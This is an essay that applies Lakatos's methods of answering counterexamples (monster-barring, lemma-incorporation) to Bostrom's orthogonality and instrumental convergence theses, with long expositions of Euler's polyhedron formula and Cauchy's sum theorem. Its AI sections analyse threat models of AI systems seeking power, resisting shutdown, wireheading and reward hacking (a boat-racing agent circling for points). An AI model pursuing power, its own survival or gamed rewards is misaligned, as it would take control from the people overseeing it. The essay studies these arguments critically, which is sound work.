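# Monster-barring and lemma-incorporation in conceptual arguments about advanced AI

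## Two general claims about advanced AI and the argument built on them

Monster-barring and lemma-incorporation are two ways mathematicians respond to a counterexample to a claim they believe they have proved. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science, described both in a series of four articles that began with *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963). Monster-barring means redefining the claim's terms so that the claim no longer covers the counterexample. Lemma-incorporation means finding the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and adding that step to the claim as a condition. People who argue about the dangers of advanced AI face a similar choice, because much of their case rests on general claims about intelligent agents, and critics have proposed counterexamples to those claims.

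Two of the claims carry most of the weight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both of them their names.

### The two theses

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" accompany "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond any human's, might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating decimals of pi.

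The claim has two important hedges. "In principle" makes it a claim about logical possibility, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may be hard in practice. "More or less" allows for exceptions. For example, he notes that a very simple mind may lack the memory for a very complex goal, and that a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

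The instrumental convergence thesis is about the means to an agent's goals. Bostrom claims that attaining any of several things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future will often be able to make that goal more likely to come about if it is still around later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. He also argues that with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, so an agent with almost any purpose has a reason to want them. Here too Bostrom notes exceptions, such as an agent that discounts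 the future so steeply that investing in new technology is not worthwhile.

The idea appeared a few years earlier in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" will show drives towards self-protection and acquiring resources, among other things. Bostrom credits Omohundro but dislikes the word "drive", because most people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons and nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Omohundro's wording is bolder than Bostrom's in covering "any design", but more guarded in defining drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Under that definition, building a system without one of these drives does not obviously refute him.

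### From the theses to catastrophe

Neither thesis is about catastrophe. Getting there takes an argument, and people disagree about what the argument is. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to". Still, the versions that philosophers discuss have a common skeleton. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, organise it around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could end in catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works with six premises from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Boiled down to the parts that concern the two theses, the argument from power-seeking is:

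1. People will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. The goals of some of these systems will differ from what people want.
3. Most goals reward gaining power, in the sense of the ability to achieve many different goals, so these systems will seek it.
4. A capable enough system could succeed, and so deprive humanity of control over its own future.

Step 1 does not rest on either thesis. Bales and colleagues report that Carlsmith supports it by arguing that systems with goals are good at complex tasks, so designers will want to build them, or training will produce them unintentionally. Step 4 also needs its own support, such as the idea that software is easy to copy and that many cooperating systems could together gain considerable power.

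The orthogonality thesis supports step 2 only by blocking the objection that any system clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind. It gives no positive reason to expect bad goals. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the way developers train their systems. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system meant to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely.

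Convergence bears on step 3, and it also does not imply danger on its own. If convergence were true but orthogonality were false because intelligence always brought benevolence, superintelligences would gather resources and spend them on human welfare. If orthogonality were true but convergence were false, a superintelligence might care only about calculating pi and do so without bothering anybody. Bostrom likewise uses orthogonality to warn against assuming "blithely" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, and convergence to warn against assuming that one with an innocuous goal will leave people alone.

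The two claims together still don't establish the conclusion. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) identified a third, implicit thesis in Bostrom's article. Thorstad finds the gap within the convergence claim itself. Even if power *would help* an agent with its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent *will pursue* power, and the claim that it will do so to the point of disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a good objection to step 3 as an inference about agents in general. How much it reassures us depends on step 2, since an agent that cares only about pi would have no such scruples.

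### Why a merely possible agent can count

Bostrom defends both theses without experiments, by describing agents that nobody has built and working out what they would have reason to do. This makes the claims conceptual. Anyone can therefore refute a claim about all possible agents by coherently describing one that breaks it, just as a geometer can refute a claim about all solids with a solid that nobody has ever carved.

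The main reason for working like this, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), is that researchers cannot ethically "test to failure" when the failure might harm a whole civilisation, so they must proceed on "sparse, indirect evidence". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, add that nobody can formally verify how present neural networks will behave, and that new abilities may emerge with little warning. They call their own claims "pre-formal conjectures" and tie them where they can to experiments on trained networks. The researcher Ben Garfinkel puts less trust in the method. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he says he thinks the classic arguments lean on fuzzy concepts and toy thought experiments, and he doubts that these are strong evidence.

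### Some possible agent, most possible agents, the agents we will build

How much damage a possible agent does depends on which agents the claim covers. Take the loose statement "intelligent agents seek power", and set against it a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to do nothing. (Bales and colleagues mention this goal as one for which resources are less useful.)

If the statement means that *some possible agent* seeks power, the idle agent is irrelevant, because only a proof that no intelligent agent could seek power would refute it. If it means that *most possible agents* do, one exception still doesn't refute it, but the critic can now ask how many other agents resemble the idle one and how anyone would count them. If it means that *the agents we will build* seek power, the idle agent matters only as far as somebody is likely to build it, which is hardly at all, since nobody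 would pay for a machine that does nothing. A useful system with the same indifference to power would matter a great deal, even if such systems were extremely rare among all possible ones.

The idle agent would refute only the claim that *every* possible agent seeks power, and Bostrom avoids that claim by saying "wide range". The idle agent also supports orthogonality, since it pairs great intelligence with a peculiar goal. A counterexample to orthogonality has to be a pairing of intelligence and goal that cannot exist, which is harder to show.

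The riskiest step in the argument is the one from "most possible" to "will build". Garfinkel illustrates this with an aeroplane. Most possible ways of building one leave at least one window open. With ten windows, this is true of 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of open and shut. But this is no reason to predict that airlines will fly with open windows, because engineers do not draw designs at random. The prediction should depend on whether the process that produces the technology favours benign versions. Bales and colleagues, developing a point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, accept that both theses could be true yet irrelevant if future systems' goals turn out to be untypical of goals in general.

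Some writers explicitly make the claim about what people will build. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges quotes and attacks the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central claim is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques. A gentle superintelligence made by a wholly different technique would not be a counterexample to that claim.

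Readers easily confuse these meanings. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post by a critic within the effective altruism movement, includes a poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies. Fourteen of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one, a much stronger claim than Bostrom's wording supports. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and a comment may have influenced the second poll, but the confusion still warrants attention.

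The same issue arises in arguments about safety proposals. Researchers often test a proposal by imagining a system that would defeat it, such as a "wireheader", which seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* warns against mistaking these cases for forecasts. The case shows that reward signals alone cannot rule out a wireheader. One possible bad agent is enough to refute a guarantee of safety, but one possible good agent is not enough to refute a prediction of disaster.

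### The proposed counterexamples, and why Lakatos

The cases that critics, and sometimes proponents, have raised are a mixed bag:

- The mind that wants to be stupid, from Bostrom's own list, is a goal that high intelligence may not be able to keep for long.
- Müller and Cannon (2021) describe a system intelligent enough to reflect on its goals, which might therefore abandon an arbitrary or unethical one.
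- The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, and also the weaker of two AIs with the same goal, which might destroy itself to make way for the stronger.
- Myopic agents give little or no weight to what happens after the current step or task, and so have little use for power later on.
- Agents that accept shutdown would let people switch them off, although survival would usually help them reach their goals.
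- Systems without goals, which Eric Drexler argues are both possible and desirable as a form of advanced AI, would fall outside step 1 altogether.
- Language models seem to grasp what people mean: when Thorstad asked one whether, to cure cancer quickly, it would infect everyone with tumours for the sake of research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

The wiki files its examples under the heading "Pathological Cases", a label Lakatos would have noticed. He wanted mathematicians to treat counterexamples with respect and not "stubbornly exorcise them by dubbing them monsters", a line quoted in *Mathematical Monsters* (2019). The same work points out that people outside mathematics also win arguments by adjusting definitions to exclude troublesome cases.

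Lakatos is especially apt because he studied arguments whose terms were still unsettled. His main example is a conjecture about polyhedra (solids with flat faces): if you count a polyhedron's vertices and faces together and then subtract its edges, you always get 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4. The hollow cube refutes the conjecture only if it is a polyhedron, and nobody had settled what a polyhedron was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that, in Lakatos's picture, concepts that are "initially ill-defined, open-ended or ambiguous" grow sharper through this kind of dispute.

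"Intelligence", "goal" and "agent" are in much the same state. Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for AI risk relies on *general* intelligence when it predicts that people will lose control, but on merely *instrumental* intelligence when it invokes orthogonality, so the two premises cannot be combined. Lakatos's distinctions are well suited to asking whether this is a refutation or a demand for better definitions. Nobody appears to have published an application of *Proofs and Refutations* to arguments about AI risk, so the comparison here appears to be new and should not be attributed to the writers who raised these cases.

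## Lakatos's methods for answering a counterexample

Lakatos set his four articles (1963–64) in an imaginary classroom. A teacher offers a proof that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Pupils named after Greek letters attack or defend the proof. Real mathematicians took most of the pupils' positions in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Lakatos rearranged this history to make the logic easier to follow, but he gives the real names and dates in footnotes.

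### Cauchy's proof

Leonhard Euler noticed the formula around 1750 and checked it on prisms, pyramids and other solids, but at first could not prove it. The teacher's proof uses an idea that Lakatos traces to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. It has three steps. For a cube, which starts at 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, they go like this:

1. **Flattening.** Imagine that the cube is hollow and has a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. The edges may bend, but the only thing missing is one face, so the total is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
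2. **Triangulating.** Draw diagonals across the remaining faces until they are all triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which cancel out. The cube's five remaining squares need one diagonal each, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. **Removing triangles.** Take the triangles away one by one. Each time, either one edge and one face disappear, or two edges, one vertex and one face do. The total stays the same in both cases. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the flat network's total was 1 all along, and the cube's was 2.

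The argument doesn't seem to depend on the solid being a cube, but the pupils ask how the teacher knows that *every* polyhedron will flatten, that *every* diagonal creates a new face, and that triangles come off in only those two ways. He admits that he doesn't know. He uses "proof" to mean a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller claims, called lemmas, but doesn't guarantee that the conjecture is true. This is Lakatos's notion of an informal proof. One advantage is that it gives critics three more claims to test.

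Bostrom's argument that most agents have a reason to survive is an informal proof in this sense, although he does not call it one. One of its lemmas is that the agent's goal extends into the future.

### Local and global counterexamples

The pupil Gamma challenges the last step. If you take a triangle out of the middle of the network, one face disappears but no edge or vertex does. The lemma about removing triangles is therefore false even for the cube, although the cube's total is still 2. Lakatos calls a case that refutes a lemma a *local* counterexample, whether or not it also refutes the main conjecture. A *global* counterexample refutes the main conjecture.

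The teacher responds by restricting the lemma to triangles on the boundary of the network. Gamma then finds a counterexample by removing boundary triangles in a particular order. Removing the eighth of the cube's ten triangles also removes two edges but no vertex, and leaves two triangles that no longer touch. The teacher could say that by "boundary triangle" he had always meant one whose removal leaves the network in one piece. He decides that this would be dishonest, and openly replaces the lemma again. The new lemma is that the triangles can be removed in *some* order that doesn't change the total before the last one.

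He could instead have kept the original lemma and limited the theorem to solids that satisfy it. But only the tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces) does, because every other solid's flat network has inner triangles. A theorem about tetrahedra alone would hardly be worth proving. So when a case refutes a step of the argument but not the conclusion, Lakatos advises looking for a better step.

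Global counterexamples are more serious. These are the main ones in the dialogue:

| Solid | V − E + F |
|---|---|
| Nested cubes: a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 |
| Twin tetrahedra: two tetrahedra joined along one edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 |
| Urchin: a spiky solid whose faces are 12 five-pointed stars | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 |
| Picture frame: a square frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 |
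| Cylinder: two circular edges, with a top, a bottom and a curved side | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 |
| Crested cube: a small cube sitting on the middle of a larger cube's top | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 |

The urchin is the hardest to picture. Its star-shaped faces pass through one another, so the middle of each star is hidden inside the solid and only the five points show. Johannes Kepler described it in 1619.

Some of these solids are less contrived than they look. Simon Lhuilier, who published the nested cubes in 1812–13, got the idea from seeing a crystal enclosed in a translucent one in a friend's mineral collection.

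### Surrender and monster-barring

Gamma gives the simplest response to the nested cubes, which Lakatos calls *surrender*. Gamma argues that a single counterexample refutes a claim about all polyhedra, so the class should scrap the conjecture and try something else. This is correct about the conjecture, but the teacher objects that Gamma would also throw away the proof, which might still prove something, if not what the teacher set out to prove.

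Delta reacts in the opposite way. He thinks that the proof has settled the matter, so if the theorem and the nested cubes clash, there must be something wrong with the nested cubes. He calls them a monster and says they are not a polyhedron at all. This is *monster-barring*. Gamma had been relying on an ordinary textbook definition, that a polyhedron is a solid with polygons for faces. Delta replaces it, and then has to keep going:

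- **Nested cubes.** Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface and not a solid. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, so it is two polyhedra, each with a total of 2.
- **Twin tetrahedra.** He adds that exactly two polygons must meet at every edge. Four meet at the edge that the twins share. He also requires a route between any two faces that does not pass through a vertex, which excludes tetrahedra that touch only at a corner.
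- **Urchin.** He now defines "polygon" as well. The edges of a polygon may meet only at its vertices, and the edges of a five-pointed star cross.
- **Picture frame.** He requires that through any point in space there be at least one plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. Every plane through a point in the frame's hole cuts its surface in two separate polygons.
- **Cylinder.** He says that an edge must have two vertices. The cylinder's circular edges have none.

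Delta presents each definition as what the word had meant all along, although nobody had stated any of these clauses before a counterexample made it useful. Another pupil, Alpha, suggests that he might as well define a polyhedron as anything for which the formula holds. Lakatos's teacher calls the method *ad hoc*, meaning that the only merit of each change is that it removes the difficulty at hand. (A pupil called Pi later takes Delta's side. Pi argues that the critics were guilty of *concept-stretching*, or widening a term to cover cases its first users did not have in mind.)

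Real mathematicians used these methods. Ernest de Jonquières, who wrote in 1890 that Cauchy's proof should have ended all doubt, proposed the test with the plane to exclude solids with tunnels. Lakatos notes that it also excludes some dented solids that have no tunnel and satisfy the formula. So a definition written to exclude one counterexample can exclude good examples too, and its author may not notice.

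Lakatos allows for a more sympathetic motive. The pupil Eta became a monster-barrer after reading an article which said that brilliant mathematicians had proved the theorem's general validity, but that it nevertheless "suffers exceptions". These claims contradict each other, and barring the exceptions removes the contradiction. But Delta's final theorem has exactly the same wording as the original conjecture, "for all polyhedra, V − E + F = 2", so somebody who reads only that sentence can't tell that its subject has changed or that anyone found a difficulty.

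### Exception-barring

Beta agrees with Delta that the claim needs limits, but objects to hiding them in a definition. He accepts that the nested cubes and the picture frame are polyhedra, and openly restricts the theorem to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the teacher reminds him of the twin tetrahedra, he also excludes solids with "multiple structure".

Lakatos uses the term *exception-barring* for restricting a claim by listing exceptions or by retreating to a safe domain, without using the proof to find the limit. Beta's list is the piecemeal version, and he has no way of knowing when it is complete. It misses the crested cube, which has no cavity, tunnel or multiple structure but has a total of 3. Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, made the same mistake in print when they thought that Lhuilier had found every kind of exception. About twenty years later, Johann Hessel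 pointed out the twin tetrahedra.

Beta then tries the other version. He reasons that the class originally believed the conjecture because it had been looking at convex solids, which have no dents or holes, so he retreats to the claim that the formula holds for all convex polyhedra. This looks much safer, but the teacher objects that there could still be an exception within the narrower domain. Gamma mentions the cylinder, which is convex, though Beta takes it for a joke. The teacher also objects that Beta has given up far more than he needed to. A cube with a small dent in its surface is no longer convex, but its total is still 2.

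Both problems arise because Beta chose convexity by looking at the examples rather than the proof. Cauchy's proof never uses convexity and works for many dented solids, so convexity does not determine where the proof works.

The boundary between exception-barring and lemma-incorporation is not sharp. Beta comes to see exception-barring as a range. Its crudest practitioners never look at the proof, better ones glance at it for inspiration, and the best analyse it closely to decide where to limit the claim. He regards lemma-incorporation, the teacher's method, as the limiting case. Lakatos also sees nothing wrong with starting from a safe claim about convex solids, provided that somebody then checks whether the proof needs convexity and removes the condition if it doesn't.

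### Monster-adjustment

Rho claims that there are no exceptions to bar, and that the urchin is a perfectly normal polyhedron. Gamma counts the urchin's 12 stars as its faces, but Rho counts the triangular points that stick out. Each star has five points, which makes 60 triangles. Counted this way, the urchin also has 90 edges and 32 vertices, so it satisfies the formula, since 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. This is *monster-adjustment*, or redescribing a counterexample so that it becomes an instance of the claim. Delta also defends the formula against the urchin, but does so by denying that the urchin is a polyhedron.

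Rho treats the crested cube similarly. The top of the large cube is a square ring around the base of the small one. Rho says that four hidden edges run across this ring, from the corners of the small cube to those of the large one, and cut it into four pieces. The total becomes 16 − 28 + 14 = 2. Ludwig Matthiessen argued in 1863 that every apparent exception has hidden edges or faces like these. Louis Poinsot, who had pointed out in 1809 that the formula fails for the urchin, wrote in 1858 that it holds for every polyhedron, including star-shaped ones. Lakatos thinks Poinsot had by then started to see triangular faces where he used to see star-shaped ones.

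Rho's arithmetic is right. Alpha grants that one can describe the urchin either way, but points out that it is still a counterexample under one of the descriptions. Rho would have to explain why that description is wrong, and his only objection is that it conflicts with the formula.

Redescribing a counterexample can help explain why it is an exception, instead of evading it. Hessel drew extra edges on exceptional solids three decades before Matthiessen did, but his aim was to compare each one with a similar solid for which Euler's formula holds.

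### Lemma-incorporation

The teacher's own method is to accept the picture frame as a polyhedron and a counterexample, then find where the proof fails. If you cut one face out of a rubber picture frame, you still can't stretch the rest flat, because of the hole through the middle. The frame therefore refutes the flattening step as well as the conjecture, which makes it both a local and a global counterexample.

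The teacher keeps the proof and changes the theorem. He calls a polyhedron *simple* if it can be stretched flat after losing a face, and he claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. This is *lemma-incorporation*, because the step of the proof that failed becomes a condition of the theorem. Although the teacher introduced the condition with only the frame in mind, it also excludes the nested cubes, the twin tetrahedra and the urchin, whereas Beta needed a separate clause for each kind of exception he noticed.

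Alpha immediately refutes the improved theorem with the crested cube, which does stretch flat. So the teacher looks for another faulty step and finds it in the triangulation. If you draw a line across the ring-shaped face, from its inner edge to its outer edge, the face stays in one piece, so you have added an edge but no new face. You need a second line to cut it in two.

Beta suggests restricting the theorem to solids with triangular faces, since those need no triangulating. This would work, but it would exclude even the cube, for which the proof holds. The teacher says Beta has picked the wrong lemma. The proof requires only that any diagonal cut its face into two pieces. He calls faces that meet this condition *simply-connected*, and arrives at the theorem that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron with simply-connected faces.

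Delta, now a convert, wants to add the lemma about removing triangles as another condition, as a precaution. But another pupil can prove that a suitable order of removal always exists if the polyhedron is simple, so the condition would be redundant. Alpha also points out that the proof relies on countless trivial facts, such as that triangles have three vertices, and nobody wants a theorem with all of those as conditions. The pupils agree to leave out anything that follows from the conditions they already have and anything obviously true, though what seems obviously true may not be.

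### The cylinder and hidden lemmas

Gamma brings back the cylinder, which seems to satisfy both conditions even though its total is 1. If you remove the bottom, you can stretch the side and the top flat, so the cylinder is simple. It also has no vertices, and therefore no diagonals. The statement "every diagonal cuts its face in two" is true by default, just as "all my yachts are blue" is true if I own no yachts.

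Alpha, who had enjoyed refuting Delta, protests that no serious mathematician would count a cylinder as a polyhedron. Delta is delighted that Alpha has become a monster-barrer. Embarrassed, Alpha instead says that the proof had always contained two further assumptions. The first is that the flattened network stays in one piece whichever face you remove. The cylinder violates this because removing its side leaves two separate discs. The second is that every non-triangular face has at least one diagonal.

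These are *hidden lemmas*, assumptions that the argument needs but nobody stated until a counterexample exposed them. Alpha is right that the proof doesn't work without them, but Gamma thinks it rewrites history to claim that everyone had them in mind. Alpha had earlier explained "simple" as "can be pumped up into a ball", which is also true of a cylinder. Gamma thinks the class had never imagined that these assumptions could fail.

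Lakatos cites J. C. Becker, who pointed out in 1869 that Cauchy had tacitly assumed that all polyhedra are simple, and called this an error. He also cites Ernst Steinitz, who later insisted that nobody could have failed to notice that Euler's theorem on polyhedra was not generally valid.

A sceptical pupil asks how adding hidden lemmas to a proof is any better than adding hidden clauses to a definition. Gamma responds by making the change publicly, accepting that the cylinder refutes the theorem, stating the missing lemma and adding it to the theorem's conditions. The argument must also rely on the lemma, since otherwise one could exclude the cylinder just as well by adding "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges".

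### The three rules and the pattern in symbols

The pupil Lambda turns this into a general principle, the *Principle of Retransmission of Falsity*, which says that whatever refutes the conclusion must also refute at least one stated premise. If the premises imply the conclusion, nothing can satisfy all of them and still violate the conclusion. The cylinder does both, so the list of premises must be incomplete.

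Lambda also proposes three rules, which in paraphrase are:

1. Try both to prove your conjecture and to refute it. List the lemmas that are not trivial, and look for counterexamples to them as well as to the conjecture.
2. If you find a global counterexample, give up the conjecture as it stands. Find a lemma that the case refutes, add it to the list if it was hidden, and make it a condition of an improved conjecture. Never dismiss the case as a monster.
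3. If you find a local counterexample, check whether it is also a global one. If it is, apply rule 2.

Alpha discovered the picture frame by following something like rules 1 and 3. He doubted the flattening step, looked for a solid that would not flatten, and found that the formula failed for it too. Critics can therefore use the steps of an argument to search for counterexamples to its conclusion.

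Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, writes the change from the original conjecture to the improved theorem in symbols. The conjecture is:

∀x(Px → Qx)

This reads "for every x, if x is P, then x is Q". Here P means "is a polyhedron" and Q means "has V − E + F = 2". The improved theorem is:

∀x(P′x → Qx)

P′ means "satisfies the premises of the proof", which here requires being simple and having simply connected faces. So "all P are Q" becomes "everything that satisfies the proof's premises is Q". The conclusion Q and the meaning of P stay the same. A monster-barrer would instead keep "all P are Q" and change the meaning of P without saying so.

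Currie also distinguishes three kinds of counterexample, according to whether the premises and the conclusion hold:

| Kind | Stated premises | Conclusion | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | At least one fails | Holds | A triangle from the middle of the cube's network | Replace the lemma with a better one |
| Local and global | At least one fails | Fails | Picture frame | Make the lemma a condition |
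| Global only | All hold | Fails | Cylinder | Find the hidden lemma and make it a condition |

These labels depend on which premises somebody has stated. The cylinder is "global only" until Gamma states the missing lemma, after which it is both local and global, like the picture frame.

The conditions in P′ also depend on which proof you started from. Gergonne had a different proof of the same formula, in which you imagine that one face is transparent and look through it at the inside of all the others. It works only if the whole inside is visible from some face. Badly dented solids have no such face, though many of them can be flattened as Cauchy's proof requires and satisfy the formula. Incorporating Gergonne's lemma would therefore give a narrower theorem than incorporating Cauchy's. If a condition seems too restrictive, the problem may be the argument it came from, and a better argument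 could do without it.

Even the conditions from Cauchy's proof are sufficient but not necessary. A picture frame without mitred corners violates both, because it has a tunnel and its front and back are each a single ring-shaped face. But it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, so it still satisfies Euler's formula (16 − 24 + 10 = 2).

The improved theorem can't explain this, since it applies only to solids that meet its conditions. Currie notes that the ordinary picture frame now satisfies the theorem trivially, because a statement of the form "if P′, then Q" is true of anything that is not P′. That may be enough for some purposes, but if the aim was to find out how V, E and F are related in *any* polyhedron, the frame still needs explaining.

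Lakatos gets further by building such solids from simpler ones. Suppose two ordinary solids, whose totals add up to 4, are glued together at two places, leaving a hole between them. Four faces disappear where the solids join. The joins also remove equal numbers of vertices and edges, which cancel out, so the new total is 0, as it is for the frame. Each tunnel subtracts 2 from the total, and a similar argument shows that each ring-shaped face adds 1. The crested cube should therefore have a total of 2 + 1 = 3, and the frame with two ring-shaped faces should have 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. Both answers are right, so the former exceptions are now examples of a more general law.

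### A second case: Cauchy's claim about continuous functions

Lakatos thought the pattern extended beyond polyhedra. *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015), an appendix to the book version of his articles, applies it to a claim from calculus. A function is continuous at a point if small enough changes in the input there make only small changes in the output, so its graph has no jump. Cauchy claimed in 1821 that if a series of continuous functions adds up to a definite value at every point, the sum is continuous too. nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* gives the equivalent claim for sequences, that if a sequence of continuous functions approaches a limit at every point, the limit function is also continuous.

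The limit of a sequence of continuous functions is not always continuous. One example is the sequence x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1. Each function is continuous. If x is less than 1, its powers shrink towards 0, but if x is exactly 1, they all equal 1. The limit is therefore 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it jumps to 1.

In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed to the counterexample that troubled mathematicians at the time, the series sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …. Its sum rises steadily towards about 1.57 as φ approaches 180 degrees, then drops to about −1.57 just beyond 180.

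Abel's remedy was to state theorems of this kind only for functions that can be written as power series (sums of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on). He thought mathematicians had trusted the general claims because they had mostly worked with such functions. Lakatos sees this as exception-barring, and it closely resembles Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra. Currie says the remedy was too drastic, because it left out many functions for which Cauchy's claim is true.

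Philipp Ludwig von Seidel found the faulty step in 1847. Cauchy argued, roughly, that for two neighbouring points, a function far enough along the sequence is close to the limit at both. That function is continuous, so its values at the two points are close together, and therefore so are the limit's.

How far is "far enough" depends on the point. With the powers of x, getting within 0.01 of the limit takes 44 steps at x = 0.9, 459 steps at x = 0.99 and 4,603 steps at x = 0.999. Cauchy's argument requires a single number of steps that is enough for every point, and here there is none, because the number grows without bound as x approaches 1. When there is such a number for every degree of closeness, the sequence *converges uniformly*, and if its functions are continuous, their limit is too.

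This is lemma-incorporation again. The conclusion stays the same, but the condition "converges" becomes "converges uniformly", which the proof already required. *Cauchy and the continuum* cites Seidel's paper under its German title, which means "Note on a property of series that represent discontinuous functions". Seidel studied these series to find out what they had in common. Lakatos credits him with being the first to state rule 2.

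The appendix also lists further stages that often follow once someone has found the faulty lemma. One is to check the proofs of other theorems for the same lemma, which may matter well beyond the original problem. Another is to recheck what people had inferred from the original conjecture, since some of it may have depended on the false part.

Cauchy returned to his theorem in 1853 and stated it with a stronger condition. Historians still disagree about whether he was correcting a mistake or spelling out what he had meant in 1821.

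## Telling an ad hoc rescue from a real improvement

The dispute over Cauchy's stronger condition of 1853 is about whether he changed his claim or only explained it. The same question comes up whenever somebody answers a counterexample by narrowing a claim, as Delta and the teacher both do. Lakatos never lists criteria for telling a legitimate revision from an evasion, but his characters' criticisms of one another suggest four tests. A revision can pass some and fail others.

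### Does anyone announce the change?

Delta's final theorem is better than the conjecture he started with, because it no longer covers the solids that violate the formula. Alpha admits that monster-barring produces "an essential improvement" but says it hides the improvement behind "surreptitious changes in the meaning of the terms".

Real mathematicians also changed their claims quietly. Poinsot's 1858 paper does not mention his change of mind about star-shaped solids. The only clue Lakatos can find is a casual opening remark that the theory of polyhedra reduces to the theory of those with triangular faces. Lakatos suggests that Poinsot had to be cryptic because scientists had no accepted way to announce such a reversal.

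Textbooks can have the same effect without anyone intending it. In 1865 August Möbius wrote a definition that excluded the twin tetrahedra, and some later textbooks repeated it without explaining its purpose. By 1962 the definition of an "ordinary polyhedron" in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* took up 45 lines. Lakatos remarks that such definitions seldom mention the monsters that led to them.

Announcing a change is not enough to justify it. Gamma proposes allowing any new condition as long as it is stated openly, and Lambda replies that this would only make Delta put his arbitrary definitions in writing.

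### Does the condition come from the argument?

Lambda's second rule requires a "suitable" lemma. Gamma thinks "suitable" is redundant, since any lemma that the counterexample violates will do. Lambda answers with the mock lemma that all polyhedra have at least 17 edges, which would exclude the cylinder because it has only two.

Lambda doesn't pursue the example, but the mock lemma wrongly excludes the cube, which has 12 edges and satisfies the formula. It also fails to exclude close relatives of the cylinder. A round wedding cake with nine tiers, for example, has no vertices, 18 circular edges and 19 faces, so its total is 0 − 18 + 19 = 1. It has enough edges to satisfy the mock lemma, and it meets the theorem's other conditions just as the cylinder did.

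By contrast, the proof needs the hidden lemma that every non-triangular face has at least one diagonal, because a face without diagonals can't be triangulated. The lemma excludes the cylinder and the cake, and it lets the cube back in. A condition that comes from the argument tends to handle cases its author never thought of, because the reasoning breaks down when the condition isn't met.

Lambda says a lemma should be in "the spirit of the thought-experiment". Gamma complains that this is mere psychology, and the standard is vague. A more practical test is to remove the condition and ask which step of the argument then fails for the excluded case. If nobody can point to one, the condition is probably ad hoc.

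Alpha tries to avoid the problem. He says that a proof already contains all its lemmas, even those nobody has written down, and that the real theorem is that the formula holds for every polyhedron on which the thought experiment works. He calls this "irrefutable", but it is irrefutable only because he can say of any apparent counterexample that the experiment doesn't work on it. Lambda insists that mathematicians also have to state what a proof has proved.

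### Does the claim still rule anything out?

Alpha sarcastically suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. This definition fails the test. Alpha calls it the "Perfect Definition" because it would end both the dispute and the need to investigate the subject for ever. No solid that violates the formula would count as a polyhedron, so the theorem would mean only that solids that satisfy the formula satisfy it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an "empty tautology".

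Some mathematicians came close to doing this seriously. Ludwig Schläfli wrote in 1852 that the urchin was not a "genuine" polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula. Richard Baltzer suggested in 1860 finding another name for solids that violate it. By contrast, Hessel used "Eulerian" only as a label for the solids that satisfy the formula, which does no harm because it leaves open which solids those are.

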